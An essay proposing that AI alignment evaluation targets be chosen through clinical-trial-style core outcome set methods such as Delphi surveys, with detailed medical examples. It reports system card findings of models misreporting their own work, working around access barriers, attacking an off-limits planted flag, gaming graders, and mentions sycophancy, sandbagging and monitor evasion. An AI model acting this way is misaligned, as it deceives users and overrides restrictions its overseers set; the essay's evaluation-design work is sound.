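# Deciding what alignment evaluations should measure through structured stakeholder consensus

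## How evaluation targets are chosen now, and what a core outcome set is

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as its designers, users or society intend, whereas a capability evaluation measures how well a system can do something, such as write software or answer chemistry questions. A system can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance by finishing a difficult programming task and then giving its user a false account of how it did so. Before anyone can write an alignment evaluation, someone has to choose its target behaviour, which is the behaviour it will measure. At present, the companies that build the systems choose most of these targets.

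Medical researchers used to choose what to measure in clinical trials in much the same way, with each team deciding for itself. Since the 1990s they have developed a procedure for choosing together. Patients, clinicians and researchers rate a long list of possible outcomes, usually in repeated anonymous surveys, and agree on a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that every trial in the area should measure. Whether a similar procedure would help with AI evaluations depends partly on how developers choose what to evaluate today.

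### What the tests look like

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes one of the simplest tests. The testers give the model a task that would normally need a web search, switch off the search tool, and count how often the final answer fails to mention that search was unavailable. The target behaviour is misleading the user about the work. At maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

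Another target is disregard for restrictions. OpenAI placed both models in simulated office work just after a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, had stopped them, and recorded whether they looked for another way to finish the task. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI treats every such attempt as unwanted, though it adds that most of the situations were low-stakes. An employee with a deadline might call some of these attempts resourceful. It is even harder to agree on whether sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, is unwanted, because those people may like it. Choosing a target therefore involves judging what good behaviour is, and people can disagree about that while accepting every measurement.

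### Two developers' lists

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It came out on September 1, 2026, two days before the card for Astra. Both cards have a section on alignment, but the headings in those sections only partly overlap.

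| Target behaviour | Anthropic, alignment part | OpenAI, alignment part |
|---|---|---|
| False reports about its own work | Yes | Yes, two tests |
| Working around restrictions | Yes | Yes, three tests |
| Reasoning about how graders will score it | Yes | Yes, as "metagaming" |
| Helping people with misuse | Yes | Elsewhere in the card |
| Factual hallucination | Yes | Elsewhere in the card |
| Ability to escape monitoring | Yes | Elsewhere in the card |
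| Unrequested contact with other AI agents | No heading | Yes, two tests |
| Bias from recognising its own output | Yes | No heading |
| Character traits | Yes | No heading |

A company may have run a test that has no heading of its own, since a broad category like Anthropic's "other concerning or surprising behavior" can cover many things. Still, the two companies clearly define alignment differently. Anthropic includes a model's willingness to help a malicious user and its factual accuracy. OpenAI puts both under other headings, and its alignment section mostly covers coding, browsing and office work. It puts its tests of emotional reliance, in which a simulated user leans on the model over a long conversation, under health.

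Results reported under the same heading are not necessarily comparable either. Both companies test for false reports about finished work. OpenAI picked coding tasks that tend to provoke dishonesty, left out the standing instructions its products use to discourage it, and found that Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Anthropic used its own automated audit and compared Mythos 5.1 with earlier Claude models. A company choosing between Astra and Mythos 5.1 can learn from the cards that each does better on this than a predecessor, but not which one misleads its users more.

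The choice of target can also decide whether a model looks better or worse than the one before it. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knows to be false when its operator's instructions ask for it and the harm seems low. If a card included only one of these honesty tests, readers would conclude that honesty had improved or worsened depending on which one it was.

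Some evaluation targets are chosen in response to incidents. OpenAI wrote one test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which difficult problems from ExploitGym played a central part. ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a system and extract a hidden piece of text, the "flag". For the new test, OpenAI took the hardest exercises and planted a second flag in the test infrastructure, where it was easier to reach but off limits to the model. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's tests of contact between agents draw on the same incident. Anthropic's heading on hacking outside the scope of a task may have a similar origin, since the company had disclosed incidents in its own cybersecurity tests shortly before.

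Testing for what has just gone wrong is sensible, but a list that grows this way reflects one company's experience, and its users have had little say in it. OpenAI does test for factual errors on real conversations that users flagged as containing them, but those users are supplying examples of a fault the company had already decided to measure. OpenAI also includes alignment tests by outside specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a research organisation.

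The lists also change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has a test called "Blocker Deception", a heading that doesn't appear in the contents of the September card. The name probably refers to models that leave known obstacles out of their reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, says OpenAI found that fault more often in the GPT-6.2 models than in Astra. Anthropic had also replaced its September model by then (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Any agreed list of behaviours would have to stay useful through several generations of models a year.

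In a joint exercise in the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, each using its own tests. Anthropic looked for sycophancy, self-preservation, help with misuse, attempts to undermine oversight, and whistleblowing, meaning that a model reports its user's apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. OpenAI looked at whether models put the developer's instructions above the user's, whether they resisted jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its rules), how often they made up facts, and whether they schemed. Claude Opus 4 resisted misuse better than OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT models, but it flattered users and blew the whistle more often, so its ranking depended on which behaviours were being compared. Neither card of September 2026 has a separate heading for sycophancy, whistleblowing or self-preservation, though Anthropic's broader categories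 may well include them.

### What researchers and governments have done about it

Evaluation outside alignment is also disordered. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test items with scoring rules). For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so nobody could check it against another. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, developers had supplied none of these settings and outsiders 16.6%. The typical benchmark came with about a tenth of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

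These figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, so they do not measure the state of alignment evaluations in particular. Some of the gaps may be in the public repositories that Reuel and colleagues used rather than in the original reports. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. This matters for any attempt to agree on targets, because two testers who agree on what to measure, and even on the benchmark, can still get different results if they set the test up differently.

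Reuel and colleagues went through 748 candidate papers to decide what a good report should contain. They kept 52, extracted 730 recommendations from them, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and people in policy. This resembles the early stages of developing a core outcome set, but the result is a format for describing a test, and evaluators need not fill in every field. The format doesn't specify which behaviours to test.

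Governments have begun to write guidance. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued advice for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to begin by stating why they are running an evaluation. They should then define precisely what they want to measure, including what they leave out, and justify the link between that concept and the tasks in the test. Only then should they survey existing public benchmarks. For each candidate, they should write down what it is meant to measure, inspect the items by hand where they can, and check that it is neither too easy nor too hard to tell models apart.

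This is good advice for someone who already has a purpose, but it offers little guidance on whose purpose should count. The selection steps rely on use cases, threat models (accounts of how harm could come about), expert knowledge and business or policy objectives, and none of them includes asking the people who will use the system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also leaves propensity evaluations, which test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, out of scope. Most alignment evaluations are of this type. The document does contain a warning that applies to them: evaluators who automate grading tend to drift away from what they wanted to know and towards whatever a machine can score easily.

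The same network had met in San Diego in 2025 to find out where its members agreed. Among other things, they agreed that evaluations need clear objectives and that testers should publish their methods. UK AISI's summary of the meeting, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists "What should evaluators prioritise?" as an open question. Testers have limited money, staff and time, and the network had not agreed on which measures should come first.

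### The same problem in clinical trials

A clinical trial compares treatments by measuring outcomes in patients, such as death, pain, fatigue or days in hospital. For decades, each research team chose its own outcomes. In 1998, Ben Thornley and Clive Adams reviewed 2,000 schizophrenia trials and counted 640 different rating instruments, 369 of which appeared in only one trial.

Doctors seldom rely on a single trial. Reviewers combine the results of several in a meta-analysis, which averages the effects the trials found and gives more weight to the more precise trials. They can only average results if the trials measured the same outcome. If two of five trials of an arthritis drug measure pain, one measures swelling, one measures the ability to walk and one measures the result of a blood test, a reviewer who wants to know whether the drug relieves pain can use only two of them. Letting researchers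 choose which outcomes to report also makes it easy to hide bad results. A team that measured six outcomes can publish only the two that came out well, and without an agreed list readers have no particular reason to ask about the rest.

Agreement among professionals turned out not to be enough, because even specialists who knew a disease well could leave out a symptom that patients lived with every day. In the early 1990s, rheumatologists agreed on a core set of outcomes for rheumatoid arthritis trials that included pain, disability, and counts of swollen and tender joints, but not fatigue. In 2002, patients attended a meeting of OMERACT, an international group that works on outcome measures in rheumatology, and told the researchers how much fatigue mattered to them. Five years later, the group recommended that trials also measure fatigue.

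System cards share some of these faults. As in medicine, readers have difficulty comparing two products and noticing what a report omits. Wasted statistical information is a smaller worry than in medicine, because nobody pools system cards in a meta-analysis. It is harder to say whether developers also overlook behaviours that matter a great deal to users, because someone would need to ask users first.

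### What a core outcome set is and how people make one

The COMET Initiative (Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials), the central organisation in this work, started in 2010 and keeps a public database of core outcome sets. Its *About COMET* defines a core outcome set as the minimum that all clinical trials of a specific condition should measure and report. Researchers can measure anything else that interests them, and the COMET Initiative expects them to do so. If AI evaluations followed the same approach, OpenAI could still plant flags in hacking exercises after an accident, as long as it also reported on the behaviours in the common list.

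Projects differ in detail, but the usual order of work is as follows.

1. Scope: the organisers decide which condition, patients, treatments and settings the set is for.
2. Long list: they gather candidate outcomes, mainly from earlier trials and from interviews with patients.
3. Survey rounds: participants rate the candidates in a Delphi survey, an anonymous survey repeated in rounds, in which they see a summary of earlier answers before rating again.
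4. Consensus meeting: members of the different groups discuss what the survey left in dispute and vote on the final list.
5. Choice of instruments: researchers select the particular questionnaire, scale or test that will measure each outcome.
6. Adoption: trial teams take up the set, often at the urging of funders and journals, and the organisers revise it when it goes out of date.

The procedure separates deciding what to measure from deciding how to measure it. For example, participants agree that fatigue matters before anyone debates which fatigue questionnaire to use. AI developers often start with the measure instead, because an existing benchmark is easy to run and people tend to use its name in place of describing the behaviour. Even after everyone had agreed on what to measure, someone would still need to establish whether a benchmark captures the behaviour it is meant to measure.

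The *COMET Handbook*, published by Paula Williamson and colleagues in 2017, describes the procedure in detail. In the same year, Jamie Kirkham and colleagues published COS-STAD, which lists eleven minimum standards for developing a core outcome set. Four standards cover scope, and under these developers should specify the setting, health condition, population and interventions. Three cover who should be involved, namely people who will use the set in research, health professionals with experience of the condition, and patients or their representatives. The other four cover the consensus process. Developers should take account of both professionals' and patients' views in the initial list, avoid ambiguous wording, decide in advance how participants will score outcomes and what will count as consensus, and set the criteria for adding or dropping outcomes in advance too.

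COS-STAD's requirements are modest. Organisers must decide what share of votes an outcome needs before they see the ratings, so that they can't pick a threshold to keep an outcome they favour. COS-STAD does not prescribe that share or require a Delphi survey. In a 2014 systematic review, Elizabeth Gargon and colleagues found 198 studies that had developed core sets for trials, and later updates raised the count above 300. Methods vary considerably among the older studies, but most recent projects use a Delphi survey, often followed by a meeting.

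No research group appears to have published a core outcome set for alignment evaluations as of December 2026, so any account of how one would work has to reason by analogy with medicine. Three of the four COS-STAD items on scope have a rough counterpart in alignment evaluation. The intervention becomes a type of system, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent. The population becomes its users, who may be professional programmers or teenagers. The setting might be testing before release or monitoring once the system is in use. The fourth item, the health condition, has no obvious equivalent, though perhaps the nearest is a kind of use, such as writing software for a company or talking to someone who is lonely.

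A panel drawing up a list for coding agents could reasonably leave out emotional reliance and would almost certainly include false reports about finished work. For a companion chatbot, the priorities might be reversed. One list for all AI systems would be like one list for all diseases. Its items would probably have to be so general, such as "honesty", that two developers could both claim to measure them while testing different things. Anthropic's two findings about Mythos 5.1 show how easily that could happen. A first attempt would be more likely to succeed if it covered one kind of system and one kind of use.

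## Drawing up the list of candidates and asking people to rate them

Suppose the organisers have settled on chat assistants that adults use for everyday advice. They next draw up the long list of candidate behaviours. Participants can hardly vote for a behaviour that isn't on the list, so the people who write it influence the result before the rating starts. Medical researchers have nevertheless given this stage less attention than the voting. In an ongoing study, *Incorporating the perspectives of people with lived experience in the long-list stage*, Livingston, Robinson and Toomey have interviewed 18 people who had worked on a core outcome set, either as developers or because they had lived with an illness. The researchers describe the existing guidance on long lists as limited. All the interviewees wanted patients included at this stage, but the ways of including them varied greatly.

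### From published studies to a long list

Organisers normally begin with the outcomes that earlier trials measured. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) recommends copying every outcome word for word, with its definition, so that outsiders can trace where an item came from. If the literature is very large, organisers can review the last five years first, then go further back and stop once older trials add nothing important. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that such a review only collects what previous researchers thought worth measuring, so organisers also search the questionnaires that patients fill in, and hold interviews or focus groups.

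The initial lists can be very long. *Core Outcomes for Colorectal Cancer Surgery* (McNair, Whistance and colleagues, 2016) identified 1,216 outcomes from published studies, patient interviews and hospital information leaflets, and reduced them to 91 survey items. *Core outcomes in neonatology* (Webbe, Duffy and colleagues, 2019), which covered newborn babies in hospital, found 216 outcomes in 76 large trials and another 146 in 62 publications on the views of parents, former patients and staff. The steering group removed 19 duplicates and grouped 239 closely related outcomes, which left 104. Participants suggested ten more in the first round, so they rated 114 in later rounds. Both projects finished with a core set of 12 outcomes.

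In the colorectal project, the research team cut the number of entries by more than nine-tenths before any patient saw a questionnaire. Some of this work is uncontroversial, as when reviewers of weight-loss surgery found 41 ways of assessing weight and combined them into one item. Other cases need judgement, and Williamson and colleagues advise having two people from different professions sort the outcomes independently, with a senior colleague to settle disagreements. The sorters also group outcomes into domains, which are broader categories such as physical function. Depending on the project, participants rate either the domains or the outcomes within them.

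Researchers have no agreed way of deciding when two outcomes are the same. *A systematic review of core outcome set development studies* (Young, Brookes and colleagues, 2019) examined 132 studies, in which the reported number of "unique" outcomes ranged from 12 to 5,776, with a median of 82. None of the studies defined how its team had decided that outcomes were different. Some teams counted wound infection at 30 days and at 90 days as two outcomes, and others counted it as one. Part of the range must come from how teams count, though illnesses also differ in how many outcomes they have. Even the 1,216 colorectal outcomes were grouped into 116 domains in an earlier abstract, *The development of a colorectal cancer surgery core outcome set*, and into 91 in the full paper.

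### What patients add

Interviews take time and money, and one project has cast doubt on whether they change the result. *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* (Remus, Smith and Wuytack, 2021) describes a core outcome set for pelvic girdle pain, a condition associated with pregnancy. Interviews with 15 women in Ireland, Sweden and Mexico produced 23 outcomes. Eight of these were missing from the published studies, including frustration, sexual functioning and the effect on family life. Four of the eight got through the survey, but none reached the final set of five. Remus and colleagues suggest that interviews may be unnecessary if patients take part in the survey and the consensus meeting.

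One project is limited evidence for that conclusion. Because of cancelled flights, only one person represented patients at the final meeting, although five other attendees had also had the condition. Attendees also considered sexual functioning important, but decided that a broader item on function already covered it. The interviews may therefore have contributed more than the final list shows.

Patients don't always volunteer what matters. Williamson and colleagues mention focus groups in which patients were reluctant to discuss sexual health and professionals had to raise it. People may be just as reluctant to tell a room of strangers that they rely on a chatbot for company, so organisers of an AI project should include private interviews.

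Most projects also include an open question in the first round of the survey. Placing it before the list lets participants name what matters most to them without prompting, while placing it at the end lets them fill gaps in the list. In the pelvic pain project, patients made 16 suggestions. The steering committee accepted 11 as outcomes, four of them new. It rejected "accessibility of treatment", for example, because access is not an outcome of treatment.

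Users of AI would probably write things like "it costs too much" or "it is taking my job". Organisers could fairly leave these out because they are not behaviours, but they should publish what they rejected. They would also need a rule for accepting suggestions. *A core outcome set for the wellbeing of healthcare professionals* (2026) describes a common rule that accepts an item only if at least two participants suggest it and it differs from those already listed. For AI, a rule like this could exclude a rare and serious behaviour that only one participant had come across.

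### Where a list of AI behaviours could come from

Organisers can draw many of the candidates for an AI list from existing sources. Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, set out how a developer's models should act. Organisers can turn each instruction into a possible failure, so that "be honest about uncertainty" becomes "sounds sure when it is only guessing". They can also use automated auditing tools such as Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025. In Petri, one model holds test conversations with the model under examination, and another scores the transcripts on a few dozen dimensions, including flattery, encouraging a user's delusions and attempts at self-preservation. System cards supply further candidates, including behaviours that developers discovered through incidents.

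All this material comes from developers and people who study AI safety, just as a review of old trials reflects the interests of trial researchers. A company is unlikely to list something it designed on purpose as a fault, such as ending every answer with a question to keep the conversation going. Users might mention this in interviews, along with lecturing or ignoring an instruction given ten minutes earlier. Interviews would probably add more to the list than they did for pelvic pain, because nobody has spent decades asking AI users what to measure.

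Merging similar candidates would be as tricky as it is in medicine. One team might list falsely claiming to have finished work and failing to mention a disabled search tool as separate candidates, while another might combine them as "gives a false account of its own work".

### How broad an item should be

Researchers call the level of detail in an item its granularity. *Core outcome domain sets for clinical trials in epidermolysis bullosa*, a protocol for research on a group of skin diseases, gives the example of "erythema", meaning redness, and the broader "cutaneous inflammation". Narrow items lengthen the list but make it easier to find a suitable measure later. Broad items make agreement easier, partly because people can agree on them while understanding them differently. Kottner, Beaton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Core outcome set developers should consider and specify the level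 of granularity* that project teams should choose a level deliberately and state it.

Sycophancy shows what this choice involves. Here it is at three levels, in words that a user could rate.

| Level | Wording | What a developer could test under it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | The assistant is not straight with people. | Almost anything from flattery to lying about finished work |
| Middle | The assistant tells people what they want to hear, even when the evidence points the other way. | Undeserved praise, easy agreement, giving way under pressure |
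| Narrow | The assistant gives a correct answer, then changes it to a wrong one because the user disagrees. | One kind of conversation, which testers can set up directly |

Nearly everyone would rate the broad item as critical, so developers would learn little from the ratings. The narrow item is clear, but covering sycophancy would take perhaps ten items like it, and covering every behaviour this way would take hundreds. The middle level is probably the best one to vote on, with two or three narrow examples printed underneath so that participants interpret each item the same way.

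The level can also affect which behaviours pass. Suppose an item needs 70% of users to rate it critical. 45% think undeserved praise is critical, 45% think giving way under pressure is critical, and 15% are in both groups. Both fail as separate items. If the organisers merge them and people rate the merged item by whichever half worries them more, 45 + 45 − 15 = 75% will rate it critical and it will pass. If people average the two halves instead, the merged item may do no better than either would alone.

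Splitting has the opposite effect when nearly everyone already agrees. If 90% of participants rate false reports about finished work as critical, dividing the item into false reports about code, searches and documents could earn it three places on a list limited to ten, displacing two other behaviours. An organiser could therefore do much to produce a particular result by splitting and merging items, without changing any votes.

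Some projects let participants decide which items to merge. In *Defining standards and core outcomes for clinical trials in prehabilitation*, which concerns programmes that prepare patients for colorectal surgery, participants cut the 27 items that had passed to 21 by merging those on physical and cardiorespiratory function. They kept "overall quality of life" and "overall health and well-being" separate because they thought the two were different enough.

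Medicine offers less guidance on ranking harms, which would make up most of a list of AI behaviours. *Inclusion of harm outcomes in Core Outcome Sets requires careful consideration* covers 100 core outcome sets with a total of 1,104 outcomes, of which only 184 were harms. Trial researchers can also group harms under a heading such as "adverse events", as the neonatal project did. AI behaviours could hardly be grouped this way, because a heading such as "bad behaviour" would cover nearly every item on the list.

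### Wording the items

McNair and colleagues wrote their questionnaire items in everyday language, with the medical term in brackets, and tested them on patients. Williamson and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that even health professionals prefer the plain version. They also recommend think-aloud interviews, in which people say what they are thinking as they answer a draft. In an interview about alignment evaluations, for example, a user might read "tells people what they want to hear" and say that this is just good manners. The organisers would then know to add "even when the evidence points the other way".

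Many terms from AI research would need plain-language versions. "Reward hacking" could become "finds a way to pass a check without doing the job", and "sandbagging" could become "deliberately does worse than it could on a test". The organisers would also have to watch for wording that implies a judgement, such as "flatters", which suggests a fault, or "encourages", which suggests a virtue. An item that mentions harm to someone will probably score higher than one that doesn't, whatever the behaviour is.

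### Defining a behaviour before building a test for it

Participants can vote on a candidate described in a plain sentence, but testers need a precise definition of what counts as an instance of it. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, argue that evaluators should write that definition before they build the test. Co-author Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research has helped bring this approach into AI from the social sciences. Evaluators start with a loose idea, such as sycophancy, and define it precisely. Then they build an instrument, such as a classifier or a set of grading instructions, and apply it to the system. They check the definition and the instrument throughout, and revise either if it is faulty.

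If evaluators don't write a definition, their decision about what counts will be hidden in the grading instructions, where only people with technical training can find it and object. A written definition lets people argue about the meaning without understanding how the grading works. Most users could say whether praising a child's drawing should count as sycophancy, even though few could criticise a classifier.

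The approach also saves effort. Workshops are too slow to repeat for every model, especially when models last only a few months. If people debate the definition once, developers can test each new version automatically against it.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this with "erasure", a term for speech that denies, ignores or lumps together social groups. An earlier paper by Corvi and colleagues had defined the term and listed twelve patterns, such as claiming that a group doesn't exist or saying that it "shouldn't get special treatment". Some people would call the second pattern erasure and others would call it fairness, and a better classifier wouldn't settle that disagreement.

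In six workshops, 23 participants gave their own definitions and examples of erasure and sorted statements into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful. They largely agreed with the existing definition but found gaps and unclear boundaries in it. Nguyen and colleagues asked them to check and refine this definition, which researchers had written, and deliberately did not give them full authority over it. In addition, 23 people are too few to show how common any objection is. A Delphi survey can do that better, so an AI project could first hold workshops on the wording and then put the revised items to a larger Delphi panel.

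Some medical surveys make the same distinction in their instructions. In *Core outcome measures for clinical effectiveness trials of nutritional and metabolic interventions*, which covers critically ill patients, the organisers told participants to rate each item without considering how anyone would assess it. AI researchers might find this difficult because they know which behaviours already have a convenient benchmark.

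### The rating scale

Participants usually rate each item from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 mean limited importance, 4 to 6 mean important but not critical, and 7 to 9 mean critical. The scale comes from GRADE, a working group on judging medical evidence. When organisers count how many people rated an item critical, they treat a 7 the same as a 9, but the difference between a 6 and a 7 can decide whether the item is kept.

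Many surveys add an "unable to score" option. In a study of children with cleft palate and fluid in the middle ear, some speech and language therapists used it for the more clinical outcomes. AI users would need it too, for items such as evading a monitoring system. The organisers should report how many people chose this option. If 60 out of 100 users can't score an item and 30 of the other 40 call it critical, the item has 75% support even though only 30% of the group called it critical.

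The length of the scale can change the result considerably. Remus and colleagues randomly assigned 205 participants to a five-point or a nine-point version of the pelvic pain survey. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as important on the short scale, and 7 to 9 on the long one. After three rounds, 24 outcomes passed on the five-point scale and 11 on the nine-point scale, with ten in common. Part of the reason may be that the passing scores made up 40% of the short scale and 33% of the long one. The middle option, labelled "unsure unimportant or important", also confused some participants, who may have chosen a higher score to avoid it.

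Remus and colleagues lean towards the five-point scale, partly because all five outcomes in the final set had passed on it and only four had passed on the other. But the five-point scale let through 24 outcomes and the other only 11, so its list was more likely to contain whatever a later meeting picked. They also cite an earlier comparison in which a nine-point scale let through nearly twice as many outcomes as a three-point scale, so longer scales are not always stricter. An AI project could use either scale, provided that it fixed the scale and the cut-off together before seeing any ratings.

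### The order of the items

Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, tested the effect of question order in a survey on surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. The survey had 30 clinical items and 38 on patient-reported quality of life. Half the participants received the clinical items first and half received them last. The typical patient rated 66% of the quality-of-life items essential when they came first and 90% when they followed the clinical items. Patients rated about 97% of the clinical items essential in either position, so those who received them first seem to have carried on giving high ratings.

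The order of the items also affected how many people replied. Among professionals, 83% returned the survey that opened with quality of life and 52% returned the one that opened with clinical items, though a reminder raised the second figure to 65%. About a quarter of the items would have passed on the ratings of patients who saw one order but not on the ratings of those who saw the other. Some of that difference is chance, because each version had fewer than 60 patients and any two groups of that size will disagree about borderline items. The jump from 66% to 90% is harder to attribute to chance.

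If an AI list opens with a page about help with biological weapons, people might then see flattery as trivial, or they might rate everything highly, as the cancer patients did. The surveys on critical illness and on healthcare workers' wellbeing both randomised the order, which spreads the influence of one item on the next over the whole list but doesn't remove it. Randomising also separates related items, which general advice on questionnaires says to keep together. A reasonable compromise is to keep each topic's items together and shuffle the order of the topics.

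### What a rating of importance mixes together

A behaviour can seem important because it would do great harm, because it happens often, or because nobody would notice it without a test. A single score from 1 to 9 combines all three. Suppose two people both give "tries to avoid being monitored" a 5, but one thinks it is disastrous and rare while the other thinks it is common and mostly harmless. Their scores match, although they disagree about both harm and frequency. Two other people may agree about the harm but give scores of 4 and 9 because they have read different news stories.

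Users are well placed to judge the harm an assistant does to them, because they know what happens when they follow bad advice or discover that a supposedly finished job is incomplete. They are less able to judge the harm of a model evading monitoring, because that depends on what the model does next. They can judge how often a behavior occurs only from their own experience, which by definition excludes successful deception.

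A good argument for keeping frequency out of the rating altogether is that the evaluation exists to measure it. If a panel drops a behaviour because it seems rare, nobody will find out whether it is. Frequency also changes quickly from one model to the next, as it did between Sol and Astra in OpenAI's planted-flag test, so an estimate of it may be out of date within weeks. A judgement of how bad such an attack would be is still valid for the next model. Even so, testers have limited time and need some grounds for testing plausible behaviours before far-fetched ones.

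Detectability can count for or against including a behaviour. If users can't spot the behaviour themselves, they have more need of a professional test. But if testers can't detect it either, listing it will produce no results until someone invents a method. Such a behaviour can still go on the list, because the choice of instrument comes later.

The organisers could therefore ask different groups different questions, without adding to the number that users have to answer. Users would say how bad each behaviour would be if an assistant did it to them or to someone they know. Evaluators and safety researchers would estimate how often current systems do it, cite their evidence, and say whether existing tests would catch it.

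Combining the answers is harder. Engineers who study equipment failures often score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. A severe, rare fault (9 × 2 × 4) then gets the same score, 72, as a trivial, common one (2 × 9 × 4). Few people would want to treat those two alike, and multiplying the scores hides the need to choose between them.

One objection to dividing the questions is that it gives power back to the experts, who could get a behaviour that users care about rejected by calling it unlikely or untestable. Developers would have a particular advantage because they hold most of the data on how people use their products. They also have an interest in which tests they face.

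The organisers can limit this by deciding beforehand how each answer will be used. Users' ratings of harm could be enough to put a behaviour on the list, and the experts' answers could affect only which tests come first and which items are marked "no reliable test yet". Experts could also propose items whose harm is hard for users to judge, giving their reasons in writing. Experts would still have considerable influence, since a behaviour marked "no reliable test yet" may go untested for years. But the users' judgement would remain on record, and developers would have to explain publicly why they had not acted on it.

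## How far patients and clinicians, or the public and AI experts, want different things measured

Asking several groups to rate a list is only worth the extra work if the groups would choose differently. Medical researchers have measured how far patients and professionals disagree about which outcomes to measure. Researchers who compare the public with AI experts have mostly asked how people feel about AI in general, which is weaker evidence of what they would want an evaluation to test.

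### A survey of dialysis patients and professionals

Haemodialysis treats kidney failure by passing the patient's blood through a machine that cleans it. In *Developing a Set of Core Outcomes for Trials in Hemodialysis* (2017), Evangelidis, Tong and colleagues asked 202 patients or caregivers and 979 health professionals from 73 countries to rate possible trial outcomes from 1 to 9. The Delphi survey had three rounds, and 838 of the 1,181 participants (71%) completed the last one. The two groups' average ratings differed on 13 outcomes.

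| Outcome | Who rated it higher | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to travel | Patients and caregivers | 0.9 |
| Dialysis-free time | Patients and caregivers | 0.5 |
| Dialysis adequacy (how well the treatment cleans the blood) | Patients and caregivers | 0.3 |
| Feeling washed out after dialysis | Patients and caregivers | 0.2 |
| Death | Professionals | 1.0 |
| Hospital stays | Professionals | 1.0 |
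| Drop in blood pressure | Professionals | 1.0 |
| Complications of vascular access (where the machine connects to the bloodstream) | Professionals | 0.9 |
| Depression | Professionals | 0.9 |
| Cardiovascular disease | Professionals | 0.8 |
| Target weight | Professionals | 0.7 |
| Infection | Professionals | 0.4 |
| Potassium | Professionals | 0.4 |

Evangelidis and colleagues conclude that patients and caregivers gave higher priority to lifestyle outcomes. Travel and time away from the machine fit this conclusion, but depression fits it less well. Depression affects daily life at least as much as travel does, yet professionals rated it almost a full point higher than patients and caregivers did.

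Patients and professionals put the same five outcomes near the top: vascular access problems, dialysis adequacy, fatigue, cardiovascular disease and death. Professionals had rated three of these 0.8 to 1.0 points higher than patients had. Two groups can therefore rate an outcome a point apart and still both want every trial to measure it.

One point is an eighth of the distance from 1 to 9, but its importance depends on where it falls. Averages of 8.5 and 7.5 are both in the range that counts as critical, while an average of 6.5 is below it. To qualify for the dialysis core set, an outcome needed an average of at least 7.5 in each group and had to meet three other conditions. If death met all four, patients rated it at least 7.5 on average and professionals rated it about 8.5 or more, so both averages were in the critical range.

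A one-point gap can also arise in very different ways. Suppose all the professionals rate an outcome 9. The patients' average will be 8 if every patient rates it 8, or if seven in eight rate it 9 and the eighth rates it 1. The groups nearly agree in the first case, but in the second a minority of patients disagrees strongly, and the organisers would want to know why.

The survey was online and in English, so it left out people without a computer or an internet connection. Patients too ill to fill in three questionnaires are probably missing too, and their priorities may have been different.

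### Whether trials measure what people would have chosen

Another way to look for disagreement is to ask whether patients and professionals would have chosen the same primary outcomes as the teams that ran published trials. The primary outcome is the one a trial team declares most important and normally uses to calculate how many participants it needs. In *Getting it wrong most of the time?*, Treweek, Miyakoda and colleagues (2022) took 273 outcomes from 20 breast cancer trials and 24 kidney trials. They listed each trial's outcomes in random order and asked 29 patients, one patient representative and 12 professionals to rank them, without saying which were primary.

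The participants ranked the trial's primary outcome first in 13 out of 46 cases, or 28%. (Two trials had two primary outcomes each.) They did so more often for breast cancer (8 out of 21) than for kidney disease (5 out of 25). In one breast cancer trial, the team had chosen the time until the cancer got worse, but the participants preferred overall survival.

Treweek and colleagues add that the primary outcome was among a person's top five about 86% of the time, so trial teams were usually choosing something important. But the trials had about six outcomes each, and a random ranking of six would put any given outcome in the top five 83% of the time, almost as often. The 28% match rate is higher than the one in six expected from guessing, but Treweek and colleagues counted ties for first place as matches, which makes a match more likely.

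Patients and professionals didn't differ in a consistent direction. In the breast cancer trials, patients ranked the primary outcome higher than professionals did in 11 of 21 cases, and professionals ranked it higher in 4. In the kidney trials, professionals ranked it higher in 16 of 25 cases, and patients in 6. In one cancer trial, professionals put quality of life first and patients put survival first, the opposite of what one might expect from the dialysis survey. The patient side in that case was only three people, so it shows little more than that such a reversal can happen. There were also few participants overall, the breast cancer group came from the researchers' own contacts, and several professionals complained that the trial descriptions were too short to judge from.

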